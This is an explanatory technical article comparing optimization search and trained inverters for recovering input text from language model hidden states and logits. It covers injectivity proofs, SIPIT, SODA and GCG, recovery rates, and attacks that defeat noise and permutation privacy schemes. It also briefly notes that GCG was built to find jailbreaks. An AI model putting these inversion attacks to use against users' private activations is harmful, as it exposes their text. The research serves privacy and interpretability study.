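# Optimization search versus trained inverters for recovering text from language model activations

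## What inverting an activation means, and the kinds of target

A language model converts the text it reads into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and does all its computation on them. Inverting a vector means recovering the text that produced it. This matters for privacy. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) describes systems in which a user's device runs the early layers of a model and sends only the resulting vectors to a server, on the assumption that nobody can read them. Inversion also matters for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, because a researcher who finds that a vector changes a model's behaviour would like to know what text it corresponds to.

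Two kinds of method are used to recover text from an activation vector. Search starts over for each vector, running candidate texts through the model until one produces a matching activation. A trained inverter is a second model, trained on many pairs of vectors and texts, that generates text for a new vector directly.

### From text to hidden states

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has about 128,000. A lookup table gives each token a vector, its embedding, with 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. A stack of layers, 12 in the smallest GPT-2 and 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, then updates the vector at every position in the text. The vector at one position after a given layer is called a hidden state, or activation.

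Layers use attention to move information between positions. In decoder-only models, the models that generate text, attention is causal, which means that position 5 can draw only on positions 1 to 5. So the hidden state of the fifth token stays the same whatever follows it, and only the last token's state depends on the whole text.

After the final layer, the model multiplies the last state by one more matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

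### The two methods as formulas

Write f(x) for whatever the model computes from a text x (one hidden state, all of them, or the logits), h* for the target, and d for a measure of distance. Search solves

x̂ = argmin over x of d(f(x), h*)

that is, it looks for the text whose activation lies closest to the target. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, state two conditions that d should ideally meet: zero for the true input, and above zero for every other input. If both hold, a search that reaches zero has found the true text, and a true minimum above zero proves that no text matches. The trouble is reaching the minimum. There are 50,257 to the power of 10 possible ten-token inputs to GPT-2, roughly 10^47. Practical methods therefore give up on trying whole texts one by one and let gradients steer. The white-box attack in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025),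 for instance, first fits continuous input vectors that reproduce the target states, and only then picks the tokens whose embeddings are most similar to them.

A trained inverter needs a collection of texts x₁, x₂, … and their activations hᵢ = f(xᵢ). Training adjusts the parameters φ of a model q to

maximise over φ the sum of log q(xᵢ given hᵢ)

so that q puts high probability on the right text for each activation. For a new target, one samples from q(x given h*), or takes the most probable text. The expensive part happens once, and each later query costs about as much as generating a sentence. This is amortization.

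The first formula depends only on the model and the target, so any text that gives a small distance is a good answer, even gibberish. The second finds the text that probably produced the activation, based on the training pairs. An inverter will therefore generate text for any vector of the right size, even one that no text produces, and its output doesn't show how well the text fits. With access to f, one can measure the fit by running the text back through f.

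### Kinds of target

A **full-state target** holds the hidden state of every position at one layer, so a text of n tokens gives n vectors. Causal attention makes these vectors unusually informative because the first depends only on the first token, the second on the first two, and so on. A true input exists because a text produced the states. The SIPIT algorithm finds its tokens one after another.

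A **single-vector target** squeezes the whole text into one vector: the last token's hidden state, a pooled embedding (an average or similar summary over positions), or one set of logits. Here too a true input exists. The capacity of the vector sets a ceiling on its length. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, give the bound: a vector of d numbers with b bits each can determine at most

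d × b / log₂(vocabulary size)

tokens. For 2,048 numbers of 16 bits and a vocabulary of 128,256, that comes to about 1,931 tokens. The bound says what could fit in principle. Kuratov and colleagues did get Llama-3.1-8B to reproduce 1,568 tokens from one vector, but they had optimized that vector for the purpose and fed it in as an input. It was not a hidden state left behind by ordinary reading, and nobody should expect one of those to be packed so efficiently.

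The amount of information available from logits depends on how many of them one sees. Skapars and colleagues tested their search method, SODA, on TinyStories-33M, a very small model, using random inputs of one to three tokens. SODA recovered 99.9% of the inputs exactly from all 50,257 logits for one output token, 34.7% from the ten largest logits, and 0.7% from the output token alone.

A **direction** is an axis in activation space. Researchers usually compute one by averaging the activations of one set of prompts and subtracting the average for a contrasting set, a method that *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) describes in full. No text produced the result, so there is no true input to recover. The averaging also removes most of what was particular to each prompt and leaves the contrast between the sets. It makes more sense to ask which texts push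 the model's state far along the axis, and many different texts may do so.

The last kind of target is a **state edited by hand**. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes additive steering, which adds a scaled direction to an activation to strengthen or suppress a behaviour. The edited vector still carries the information from the original text, shifted by the edit. But Mishra and colleagues prove that almost surely no text produces this vector, so a search that never reaches zero error on it has not failed.

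### When the target determines the text

For the first two kinds of target, a true input exists. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, published at the ICLR conference in 2026, that different texts almost never share an activation, even though several components of a transformer (the architecture behind these models) can map different vectors to the same output. If two texts did share an activation, no method could tell which one had produced it.

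Let r(s; θ) be the final hidden state of the last token when a model with parameters θ reads prompt s. The theorem assumes

- a decoder-only transformer with at least one attention head in each block, a finite vocabulary and a finite maximum length;
- components that are all real-analytic, meaning that around every point each one equals its own Taylor series;
- starting parameters that come at random from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian;
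- training by any finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Then, with probability one, the map from prompts to last-token states is injective, meaning that any two different prompts give different values of r. As for the condition on components, Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed 18 widely used architectures, and all of them use real-analytic activation functions.

The proof fixes two prompts s and s′ and studies the squared distance between their states as a function of the parameters:

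g(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The function g is real-analytic in θ, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. For example, a nonzero polynomial in one variable has finitely many roots, so a random point on the line misses them all with probability 1. It is therefore enough to find one θ that gives the two prompts different last states. If the prompts differ in their last token, we can set the layers' outputs to zero, so that the last state is just embedding plus position, and give the two tokens different embeddings. If they first differ earlier, we can set one attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the mismatch and copies it. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, and a finite union of sets of measure zero has measure zero, so random parameters give every pair different last states with probability 1.

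That argument covers untrained models. To extend it to training, the proof treats one gradient step as a map from parameters to parameters and shows that, outside another set of measure zero, this map cannot shrink a region to zero volume. The parameters therefore still have a density after any finite number of steps, so they still have zero probability of landing in the bad set.

The result also applies to full-state targets, because the states of all positions at any layer determine the last one. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends it to the model's next-token probabilities, and so to a full set of logits. It does not cover pooled embeddings from encoder models, because it holds only for decoder-only models.

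The theorem also assumes exact real arithmetic. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to every layer and to optimizers such as Adam, but excludes clipping of weights or gradients and low-precision updates. Large models are routinely trained with both gradient clipping and low precision, so the theorem gives strong reason to expect injectivity in any real model but doesn't quite prove it.

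### The collision tests

Nikolaou and colleagues therefore also searched for collisions. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two large text collections (C4 and The Pile) and Python code on GitHub, and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion in all. With a collision threshold of 0.000001, no two prompts collided in any model at any layer they checked. The smallest distance in TinyStories-33M was 0.029 at the first layer and 2.793 at the last. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest first-layer distance was only 0.001.

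In a harsher test, they took the ten prompts whose states lay closest to others, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the resulting states in GPT-2 Small and Google's Gemma3-1B. Again they found no collisions. They report comparing more than 343 billion pairs per model. That figure fits Gemma's large vocabulary, which gives about 34 billion pairs for each of the ten prompts, but the same calculation for GPT-2 gives a total of about 13 billion.

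In both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the texts with the closest activations were pairs of Python snippets that differed by little more than newlines at the end. In another test, 10,000 different 50-token Wikipedia passages all ended with the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox and a lazy dog. The next word was "dog" every time, but the last-layer states in Llama-3.1-8B stayed at least 6.2 apart because they still reflected the text before that sentence.

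Five billion pairs is a tiny fraction of all possible pairs, and an exact match would be surprising anyway in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The most useful result of the tests is the size of the gaps they found, which determines how much noise an inversion can tolerate.

### Unique does not mean easy to find

The theorem guarantees that exactly one of perhaps 10^47 possible answers is right, but it doesn't provide a way to find it. Nikolaou and colleagues state that recovering the text efficiently from the last state alone remains future work. Their own algorithm needs the state at every position.

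Skapars and colleagues found that inversion quickly gets harder as the input gets longer. When the inputs were random tokens and SODA was given all of GPT-2 Small's logits for one output token, it recovered 99.9% of one-token inputs, 93.7% of five-token inputs, 29.4% of seven-token inputs and 0.2% of ten-token inputs. The search failed to find nearly all the ten-token inputs, although there is no theoretical reason to think they were any less unique.

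Hu and colleagues found the same gap with a different kind of target. They told a model in a hidden prompt to love some animal, had it write number sequences, and tried to recover the prompt from the sequences. In theory, with unlimited data, the true prompt fits better than any other. They ran seven standard text-optimization methods 20 times each, and none named the animal. One of them, GCG, which uses gradients to guide single-token swaps, found prompts that fit the data better than an empty prompt, but they were gibberish. When the researchers first fitted continuous vectors and then asked the model to put them into words, it named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. So the sequences did contain the information, and the other methods had failed at optimization.

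### Rounding and noise

Suppose m is the smallest distance between the states of any two texts in a set. Von Strauss proves that the set tolerates noise of exactly m/2. Smaller noise moves two states towards each other by less than m in total, so they cannot meet, but larger noise can move the two closest states to the point halfway between them. On the prompts that Nikolaou and colleagues tested, the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B therefore tolerates noise of about 0.0005 in the worst case. The figure for all possible prompts could be lower but not higher.

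Rounding is a kind of noise. Using a sample drawn from 100,000 texts, Von Strauss stored the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the 16-bit format the model ran in, then rounded them to 8 and to 4 bits. No two texts had identical activations at 16 or 8 bits. At 4 bits 1,713 pairs did, mostly in the deeper layers, and no method could tell the texts in those pairs apart from the rounded activations alone. This is consistent with Nikolaou and colleagues, who report no collisions at 4 bits, because they rounded the model's weights, not its activations. Rounding the weights gives a slightly different model, which still computes its activations at finer precision.

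The half-gap rule also applies to hand edits. If an edit moves the vector less than half the distance from the original text's state to the nearest other text's state, the original text is still the closest match, and a perfect search would return it. A larger edit may make another text the closest match.

### Measuring a recovered text

*Exact match* is the share of test texts that a method recovers with every token right and in order. A text with one wrong token counts as a failure, so many papers also report *token accuracy*, the share of positions with the right token.

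*Token F1* is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of guessed tokens that occur in the true text) and recall (the share of true tokens that occur in the guess), given here on a scale from 0 to 100. It ignores token order. *BLEU*, which comes from machine translation, measures precision for runs of one, two, three and four tokens, takes the geometric mean of the four values, and penalises guesses that are too short. It rewards correct order only within these short runs.

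*Embedding cosine similarity* measures the angle between the vectors that a separate embedding model produces for the two texts, so it can credit a paraphrase. *PTP* (2026) similarly distinguishes token-level reconstruction, which requires the target model's own tokenizer, from semantic reconstruction, which does not.

Take an invented sentence, "Anna owes Ben forty dollars for the concert tickets", and three guesses, counting each word as a token.

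| Guess | Token accuracy | Token F1 | BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ben owes Anna forty dollars for the concert tickets | 78% | 100 | 65 |
| Anna owes Ben forty dollars for the theatre tickets | 89% | 89 | 75 |
| Anna still has to pay Ben $40 for the gig | 11% | 42 | 0 |

Exact match is zero for all three guesses. The guess that gets the debt backwards has a perfect token F1, and the one with the wrong kind of ticket has the highest BLEU score. The third guess keeps the meaning best but has the lowest score in every column.

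Published results also depend on the measure, so a score is hard to interpret unless its measure is named. In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025), one set of guesses scores 36 on BLEU, 60 on token F1 and 81 on cosine similarity. The ranking of methods can change too. Skapars and colleagues compared GCG with PEZ, a search that works on continuous embeddings. PEZ led on exact match, 14.1% to 11.8%, but GCG led on token accuracy, 29.1% to 17.7%, and on cosine similarity.

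Cosine similarity needs particular care because even poor reconstructions can score far above zero. In the same study, a method that got no token right in any position scored 61.5 out of 100. On longer texts containing made-up personal data, the method with the highest cosine similarity recovered 2 private tokens, while SODA, with a lower similarity, recovered 139.

*Re-encoding error* is the distance between the target and the activation the model produces when run on the recovered text. Computing it doesn't require the true text. Słowikowski and Majewski tracked this error while inverting full-state targets from GPT-2. For prompts they had recovered perfectly, the running total stayed near 10^-11. A single wrong token raised it, and by the end of the text the total for imperfectly recovered prompts was about ten orders of magnitude higher. Directions and edited states have no true text,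 so every other measure in this list is undefined for them. Re-encoding error still works for an edited state, and for a direction the nearest equivalent is how far the recovered text moves the model's activation along that direction.

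## Searching one token at a time when every position's state is known

A ten-token input to GPT-2 is one of about 10^47 possibilities. A search that has only the last token's state must find all ten tokens at once. The search is far easier with the states of all ten positions, because each state can be used to check one token.

### Why causal attention splits the problem

Under causal attention, the state at position t depends only on tokens 1 to t. If we already know tokens 1 to t − 1 (the prefix), the only unknown that affects this state is token t, which in GPT-2 has 50,257 possible values, few enough to try them all. We append each candidate to the prefix, run the model up to the layer the known state came from, and keep the token whose state matches. The first position has no prefix, so the search can start there and move right, adding each token it finds to the prefix for the next position.

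Ten tokens therefore need at most 10 × 50,257 = 502,570 checks.

Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, described this search and pointed out that its efficiency depends on different tokens giving different states after the same prefix. If two tokens matched the target at every position, the search would have to follow both each time, and a 50-token prompt would have 2^50 branches, about 10^15.

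Nikolaou and colleagues derive this from their injectivity theorem. They cut the model off after the target's layer and treat position t as the last one. The theorem then applies to texts that share a prefix and differ only in their final token, so these almost surely have different states. In their collision test, they checked this condition by appending every token in the vocabulary to ten prompts.

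### SIPIT step by step

Nikolaou and colleagues built a version of this search called SIPIT (Sequential Inverse Prompt via ITerative updates). It takes the states of every position at one layer, the model up to that layer, and a tolerance ε. F(v) is the state at position t when token v follows the prefix, and h* is the target state at that position. At each position, SIPIT does the following.

1. It puts a continuous vector e, the proxy, where the token's embedding would normally go, runs the model, and computes the error ½‖F(e) − h*‖².
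2. It takes the gradient of this error with respect to e and moves e a small step downhill.
3. It ranks the vocabulary by distance from e and picks the nearest token it hasn't tried yet.
4. It runs the model on that token. If F(v) lies within ε of h*, it accepts the token and moves to the next position. Otherwise it crosses the token off and goes back to step 1.

The gradient only decides the order in which SIPIT tries tokens. Because step 3 never repeats a token, the search reaches the right one within 50,257 tries even if the gradients are useless. Capping the gradient's length at 1 and moving the proxy onto the nearest untried token after every 50 candidates also affect only the speed. Thomas and colleagues use a different order, starting with the tokens to which a language model assigns the highest probability.

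Let Δ be the smallest distance between the states that any two tokens give after the current prefix. By the half-gap rule, at most one token passes the acceptance test if ε is less than Δ/2. The right token passes if the noise in the target is no larger than ε. When both conditions hold at every position, SIPIT recovers the exact text with probability one, in at most n × |V| tests for n tokens and a vocabulary of size |V|.

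The rule is less strict here than for a single vector because Δ covers only texts that share a prefix and differ in one token. The smallest distance among these texts is at least as large as the smallest distance among all texts.

"Linear time" means that the number of tests grows in proportion to the length of the text. A test late in the text takes somewhat more compute than an early one because attention covers more positions.

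In practice, nobody knows Δ without running the whole vocabulary. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest starting with a small ε and raising it only if no token passes, or setting it from states whose text is already known. In the earlier study, Thomas and colleagues tuned a separate threshold for each layer on 50 prompts. They had few errors, mostly because the threshold was loose enough to accept a likely but wrong token that was tested early, although the right token would usually have been closer. This happened around newlines and hyphens, and where a word was accidentally repeated. Testing the whole vocabulary and taking the closest token would avoid the problem but require much more computation.

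The pseudocode in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* accepts the first candidate under the threshold, as SIPIT does, although Nikolaou and colleagues write that this earlier method must score every token before choosing one. SIPIT adds the proof and a way to order candidates that doesn't need a language model's predictions of the text.

### How much text the search recovers

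| Study | Model | Prompts | Length in tokens | Recovered exactly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | 100 | 20 | 100% |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | GPT-2 | 150 | 100 | 100% |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | Mistral-7B, 4-bit weights | 50 | 10 | 100% |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit weights | 50 | 10 | 100% |
| Thomas and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 1,000 | up to 50 | 100% at all six layers tested |
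| Thomas and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 1,000 | up to 50 | 100% at layers 1, 6, 11 and 16; 99.9% at layer 21; 99.7% at layer 26 |

Perfect recovery is expected, because the theorem implies that trying every token will work unless rounding interferes. When Nikolaou and colleagues replaced the gradient-guided order with a random one, the search still recovered every GPT-2 prompt but took about 140 times as long. The small number of tokens the gradient-guided order needs is more informative. On average, SIPIT tested 0.19% of Mistral's vocabulary (about 60 tokens) and 0.21% of Llama's (about 270), whereas a random order would test half the vocabulary.

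Nikolaou and colleagues tested a baseline that also used gradients, adapted from a method for finding prompts that match images. It recovered none of the GPT-2 prompts, so gradients alone are evidently not enough.

The 150 longer GPT-2 prompts came in equal parts from the model's training data, Wikipedia and random token sequences. SIPIT recovered all of them, and the random sequences were, if anything, quicker to invert. SIPIT is not trained on example texts, so its success does not depend on a prompt resembling them.

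The evidence on how depth affects accuracy comes from Thomas and colleagues, who took their test prompts from web pages newer than the models' training data. Their only two scores below 100% came from the deepest layers they tested in Llama, where one and three prompts in a thousand failed. Nikolaou and colleagues' layer-by-layer results for GPT-2 give only running times, which rose slightly with depth.

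Nikolaou and colleagues present the tests with 4-bit weights as evidence that SIPIT tolerates noise. Whether the tests show this depends on which model the search ran. If the search used the same rounded weights as the model that produced the states, there would be no noise to tolerate, and the right token would match anyway.

### Committing to a token only once

SIPIT tests a real token after every gradient step. Słowikowski and Majewski's variant keeps the proxy continuous and looks for a token only after the optimization at that position is over. They tried it on last-layer states from GPT-2 Small, mostly for the first ten tokens of web pages in the C4 collection.

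At each position, the Adam optimizer adjusts the proxy to reduce the mean squared error between its state and the target. It stops when the error falls below 0.0001 or it reaches its step limit. Plain Adam was unstable, with an early spike in the error that could send the search in the wrong direction, so the method shrinks the step size over time and caps the gradients. The method then lists the tokens whose embeddings are nearest to the proxy, up to a fixed number called the candidate window, and runs the model on each in turn. It commits to the first token whose state matches the target. If none matches, it commits to the nearest one and moves to the next position.

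| Setting | Step limit | Candidate window | C4 prompts | Exact match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | 600 | 100 | 100 | 35.0% |
| Baseline | 1,000 | 2,000 | 450 | 66.9% |
| High-accuracy | 2,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 97.5% |

Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the rise from 66.9% to 97.5% to the wider window, but the step limit also doubled. In a separate test, they held the window at 2,000 tokens and varied only the step limit. Exact match rose from about 14% at 250 steps to 84% at 2,000 steps, so perhaps half of the improvement came from the extra steps. A precise split is impossible because the sample sizes also differ.

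The window does matter, though, because a wider one can recover tokens that more optimization steps can't. At the positions the method got wrong, the right token typically never became the nearest one to the proxy, however long the optimization ran. A window of 10,000 tokens already covers a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary. Extending it to all 50,257 would turn the final stage into the exhaustive check, which can't miss the right token as long as the prefix is correct and the tolerance is tight enough.

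On the same 100 prompts, the baseline setting recovered 73%, the high-accuracy setting 96% and SIPIT 100%. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the gap to how often each method tests real tokens. That seems right, because the proxy usually ends up near the correct token, and SIPIT keeps testing tokens until one matches, while the variant stops at the edge of its window.

### Which tokens fail

The baseline setting got 542 tokens wrong over 450 prompts. Of these, 417 begin with a space, which in GPT-2's vocabulary marks the start of a word. The most frequent failures were "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Słowikowski and Majewski's explanation is that the embeddings of very common words are close together, so a tiny error in the proxy can rank a wrong neighbour first. The embeddings of names, technical terms and digits are farther from their neighbours. If this is right, the sensitive parts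 of a text are the easiest to recover, and a random password may leak more easily than ordinary prose.

The counts alone don't show that common words are harder to recover. Most tokens in English text begin with a space, and "the" is very common, so both would top a list of failures even if every kind of token failed equally often. Only about 149 of the 450 prompts contained an error, an average of 3.6 wrong tokens per failed prompt, so many of the 542 errors must have come after an earlier mistake had corrupted the prefix. A better measure would be the failure rate for each kind of token, counting only the first error in each prompt. SIPIT's speed on random sequences does fit the idea that common words are harder, since random sequences contain few of them.

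### How the search detects its own errors

The running total of re-encoding error stays close to zero until the first wrong token and then jumps. Under causal attention, each state depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so the right token after the right prefix reproduces the original state apart from rounding. A wrong token gives a state at least Δ away. Every later position then has a wrong prefix, so even the right token no longer reproduces its target state, and the error keeps growing.

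The first jump in the total therefore marks the first wrong token, and everything before it is correct.

Anyone with the target and the model can compute the re-encoding error for the output of any method. Słowikowski and Majewski therefore overstate the difference when they treat this signal as a benefit of committing only once and argue that SIPIT gives it up in return for speed. SIPIT computes the error for every token it tries, because it accepts a token only if this error is within a limit. If no token in the vocabulary passes, the prefix is wrong, the model is the wrong one, or the noise exceeds the tolerance.

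Their own variant makes little use of the signal. After a failed position, it continues with a prefix that is probably wrong. An obvious improvement would be to return to the position of the first jump and widen the window there.

### What the method needs

The search repeats the original computation, so it needs the exact weights of every layer up to the one the target came from. A fine-tuned copy of the model would generally give different states. Even identical weights can give different numbers because, as Thomas and colleagues explain, a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions, and parallel GPU threads don't always add in the same order. Differences in hardware have a similar effect. A practical search therefore can't set ε to zero.

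The search also needs the state of every position. An attacker might get these states from a leaked cache, from a service that splits a model between several machines, or from an interface that returns intermediate states. Shuffling the states gives little protection, since Thomas and colleagues extended their attack to permuted hidden states and broke three privacy schemes that relied on permutation. The model must also use causal attention. In an encoder that reads in both directions, the first state depends on the whole text, so the search cannot recover the first token before the others.

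If only the last state is known, the search has no states to check the first nine tokens of a ten-token prompt against, so it has to test whole texts again. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, incorrectly describes SIPIT as reconstructing a prompt from its last token's state.

Finally, the noise has to be small, and how small may depend on the length of the prompt. Von Strauss found that the distance between the hardest-to-separate prompts, per token in which they differ, shrinks as prompts get longer. Those prompts didn't have to share a prefix, so the result applies only indirectly to a search that fixes one. In a small trial of prompts with more than 200 tokens each, Thomas and colleagues still recovered nearly all of them.

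Deliberately adding noise to the states is the natural defence. On GPT-2, Bell's "full-trajectory inverter" recovered 94% of prefixes exactly from clean states and none after he added Gaussian noise. To limit the damage to the model's predictions, he put more noise on the coordinates that matter less to them. Even so, none of the 1,536 noise settings he tested kept the states even moderately useful while giving moderate privacy. The attacker in that test only had to pick the right prompt from a list, which is easier than reconstructing it. Weaker noise may not be enough. *Hidden No More*, the ICML 2025 version of Thomas and colleagues' work, reports that their attack remains effective against various noise-based defences.

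## Searching for the whole input at once from a single vector

If the only target is the last token's state, or the logits computed from it, the search can't check tokens individually, because every token affects the same vector. A ten-token guess with nine correct tokens still gives the wrong vector, and the error is a single number that doesn't show which token to change. The tokens also interact through attention, so the right token at position 3 may not reduce the error while its neighbours are wrong. The search therefore has to work on all positions together, and it can't confirm any token until the whole guess is right.

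### Swapping tokens with GCG

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) is the best-known method for this. Zou and colleagues introduced it in 2023 to find jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safety training), but it works with any error that has a gradient.

GCG represents each token as a one-hot vector, which has an entry for every token in the vocabulary, 1 for the chosen token and 0 for the rest. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the token's embedding, which replaces a lookup with arithmetic that has a gradient.

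1. Run the model on the current text and take the gradient of the error with respect to every one-hot entry. This estimates, for each position and each token in the vocabulary, how the error would change if that token went there.
2. Build a batch of candidate texts, each with one swap. The position is random, and the new token is a random pick from the k tokens with the best estimates at that position.
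3. Run the model on all the candidates and keep the best one.

The estimate in step 1 is rough because it describes the effect of mixing in a little of a new token, whereas a swap replaces the old token completely. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) tested the estimate in *ADAPT* while using GCG to push the state of Google's Gemma 2 2B along chosen directions. Helpful swaps came almost evenly from all parts of the gradient's ranking, although the largest improvements were concentrated near the top. Runs from the same starting prompt also ended at quite different activations, which suggests that GCG often gets stuck in local minima, where no available swap helps.

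Skapars and colleagues ran GCG for 700 steps with 700 candidates per step, or about 490,000 texts per search. It recovered 11.8% of random inputs of one to ten tokens from the logits of TinyStories-33M.

### How SODA works

SODA (Sparse One-hot Discrete Adam) searches over mixtures of tokens instead of swapping whole ones. Each position i has a list of scores zᵢ, one for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1,

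ĥᵢ = softmax(zᵢ / τ)

and the model receives the weighted average of all the token embeddings at that position. The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the top score. All scores start at zero, so the first input is the plain average of the whole vocabulary at every position. SODA then repeats these steps.

1. Run the model on the mixtures, measure the distance between its logits and the target logits, and take the gradient g of this distance with respect to the scores.
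2. Update the scores with a modified version of the Adam optimizer, where η is the learning rate and ε prevents division by zero:

   m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

   v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

   z ← z − η m / (√v + ε)

3. Multiply all scores by a number λ slightly below 1. This is the decay.
4. Take the highest-scoring token at each position and run the model on that real text. If its logits match the target up to numerical error, stop and return the text.
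5. At regular intervals, reset m and v to zero. At much longer intervals, also replace the scores with small random numbers, which restarts the search from a new place.

Here m is a running average of recent gradients and v is a running average of their squares. Both start at zero and are too small at first, so standard Adam divides each by a correction factor. SODA omits this bias correction. For GPT-2 XL, Skapars and colleagues reset m and v every 50 steps and restarted every 1,500, with a limit of 100,000 steps, so one search can include more than 60 restarts.

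The stopping test in step 4 is reliable when SODA has all the logits, because different texts almost never share a full set of them. In that setting, every text SODA accepted was the true one. The test is far less reliable when SODA has only the text of a short output. On inputs of up to three tokens, 98.2% of the texts it accepted were wrong when it compared one output token, 48.8% when it compared ten, and none when it compared 50.

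SODA requires the input's length in advance, but this is a minor limitation. When Skapars and colleagues ran it with the wrong length, for inputs of one to five tokens, it never found a false match. One can therefore try length one, then two, and so on until SODA finds a match.

### From logits to the final hidden state

SODA's target is the logits at one position, which the model computes from that position's final hidden state in two steps. Let r be the state after the last layer. The model first normalizes it. In Llama and Qwen models, this means dividing r by its root mean square and multiplying each coordinate by a learned weight:

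u = a ⊙ r / √(mean of r²)

(This leaves out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.) GPT-2 uses an older variant that subtracts the mean of r first and adds a learned bias at the end. The model then multiplies u by the unembedding matrix W, which has one row per token in the vocabulary, to get the logits:

ℓ = W u

Normalization discards the length of r, and in GPT-2 also its mean. Multiplying by W normally loses nothing, since it turns 768 numbers into 50,257. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) use this fact to compress the output in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*. D + 1 suitably chosen log-probabilities are enough to reconstruct a state of D numbers up to a fixed linear transformation. In practice, the researchers use about a hundred more because the rows of W for some tokens are nearly redundant.

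Many services return log-probabilities instead of logits. These work just as well, because they differ from the logits only by a constant added to every entry. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) point out in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* that subtracting the mean from each removes this difference.

Anyone with the model's weights and the last token's final-layer state can therefore compute the logits and run SODA on them, so SODA's success rates apply to that state too. They don't apply to a single state from an earlier layer, such as layer 6, because computing the logits from there also requires the states at other positions. The same search could minimize the distance between states instead, but its success rate might be quite different.

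Even at the last layer, the choice of distance matters. Write Δu for the difference between two normalized states. The squared distance between their logits is

sum over i of σᵢ² (vᵢ · Δu)²

where the vᵢ are the singular directions of W, perpendicular axes that W stretches by the factors σᵢ. A distance between states treats all these axes alike, whereas a distance between logits gives most weight to the axes that W stretches most. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, examined the 5% of axes with the smallest factors in ten models. Changes along them moved the logits less than random changes of the same length, yet changed the predicted probabilities several times as much. The two distances reach zero at the same text, but a search would follow different gradients to get there.

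One could also compare the probabilities directly, but this would probably make inversion harder. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, replaced one word with a synonym in each of 100 Wikipedia texts and compared the model's predictions before and after. Far from the swapped word, the KL divergence, which depends mostly on the probable tokens, could fall to zero while many bits of the full probability vector still differed. Information about early words evidently survives in the probabilities of improbable tokens. A plain distance between logits gives those tokens as much weight as the probable ones.

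This fits SODA's low success rate of 34.7% when it had only the ten largest logits for one output token. More output tokens can make up for the missing logits. With the ten largest logits for each of 25 output tokens, the rate rose to 90.8%.

### How recovery falls with length

Skapars and colleagues tested five models with 1,000 random-token inputs of each length. The table shows the percentage of inputs that SODA recovered exactly from the full logits for one output token.

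| | TinyStories-33M | GPT-2 Small (85M) | GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | Qwen-2.5-0.5B | Qwen-2.5-3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layers | 4 | 12 | 48 | 24 | 36 |
| Vocabulary | 50,257 | 50,257 | 50,257 | 151,936 | 151,936 |
| 1 token | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 2 tokens | 100.0 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 96.2 | 99.6 |
| 3 tokens | 100.0 | 99.3 | 99.7 | 93.2 | 93.8 |
| 4 tokens | 99.4 | 97.3 | 98.9 | 87.2 | 74.1 |
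| 5 tokens | 98.5 | 93.7 | 92.2 | 67.4 | 42.4 |

For TinyStories-33M, the average over all lengths from one to ten is 79.5%, which implies about 59% for lengths six to ten.

Skapars and colleagues conclude that model size is a weak predictor of success and suspect that vocabulary size matters more, because it determines the number of possible inputs. The GPT-2 results support this for inputs of up to five tokens, since GPT-2 XL is about as easy to invert as GPT-2 Small despite being almost 18 times the size. Similarly, the BLEU score of Morris and colleagues' trained inverter varied by less than a point between sizes of GPT-2. But vocabulary can't be the whole explanation. The two Qwen models share a vocabulary, and the larger one is clearly harder to invert at five tokens. TinyStories-33M and GPT-2 Small also have vocabularies of the same size, yet SODA failed on 1.5% of five-token inputs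 for TinyStories-33M and 6.3% for GPT-2 Small.

Gradients still make the search much more efficient than trying inputs at random. On TinyStories-33M, SODA always found the right two-token input within 1,000 steps, out of about 2.5 billion possibilities. But the number of steps needed grows roughly exponentially with length, and on some longer inputs the search makes no progress for thousands of steps. More steps might recover some of the longer inputs that SODA missed.

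SODA recovers the first and last tokens more often than those in between. This is unsurprising for the last token, since the logits probably retain most of the information about it. Skapars and colleagues have no explanation for the first token, but say that other optimization methods show the same pattern.

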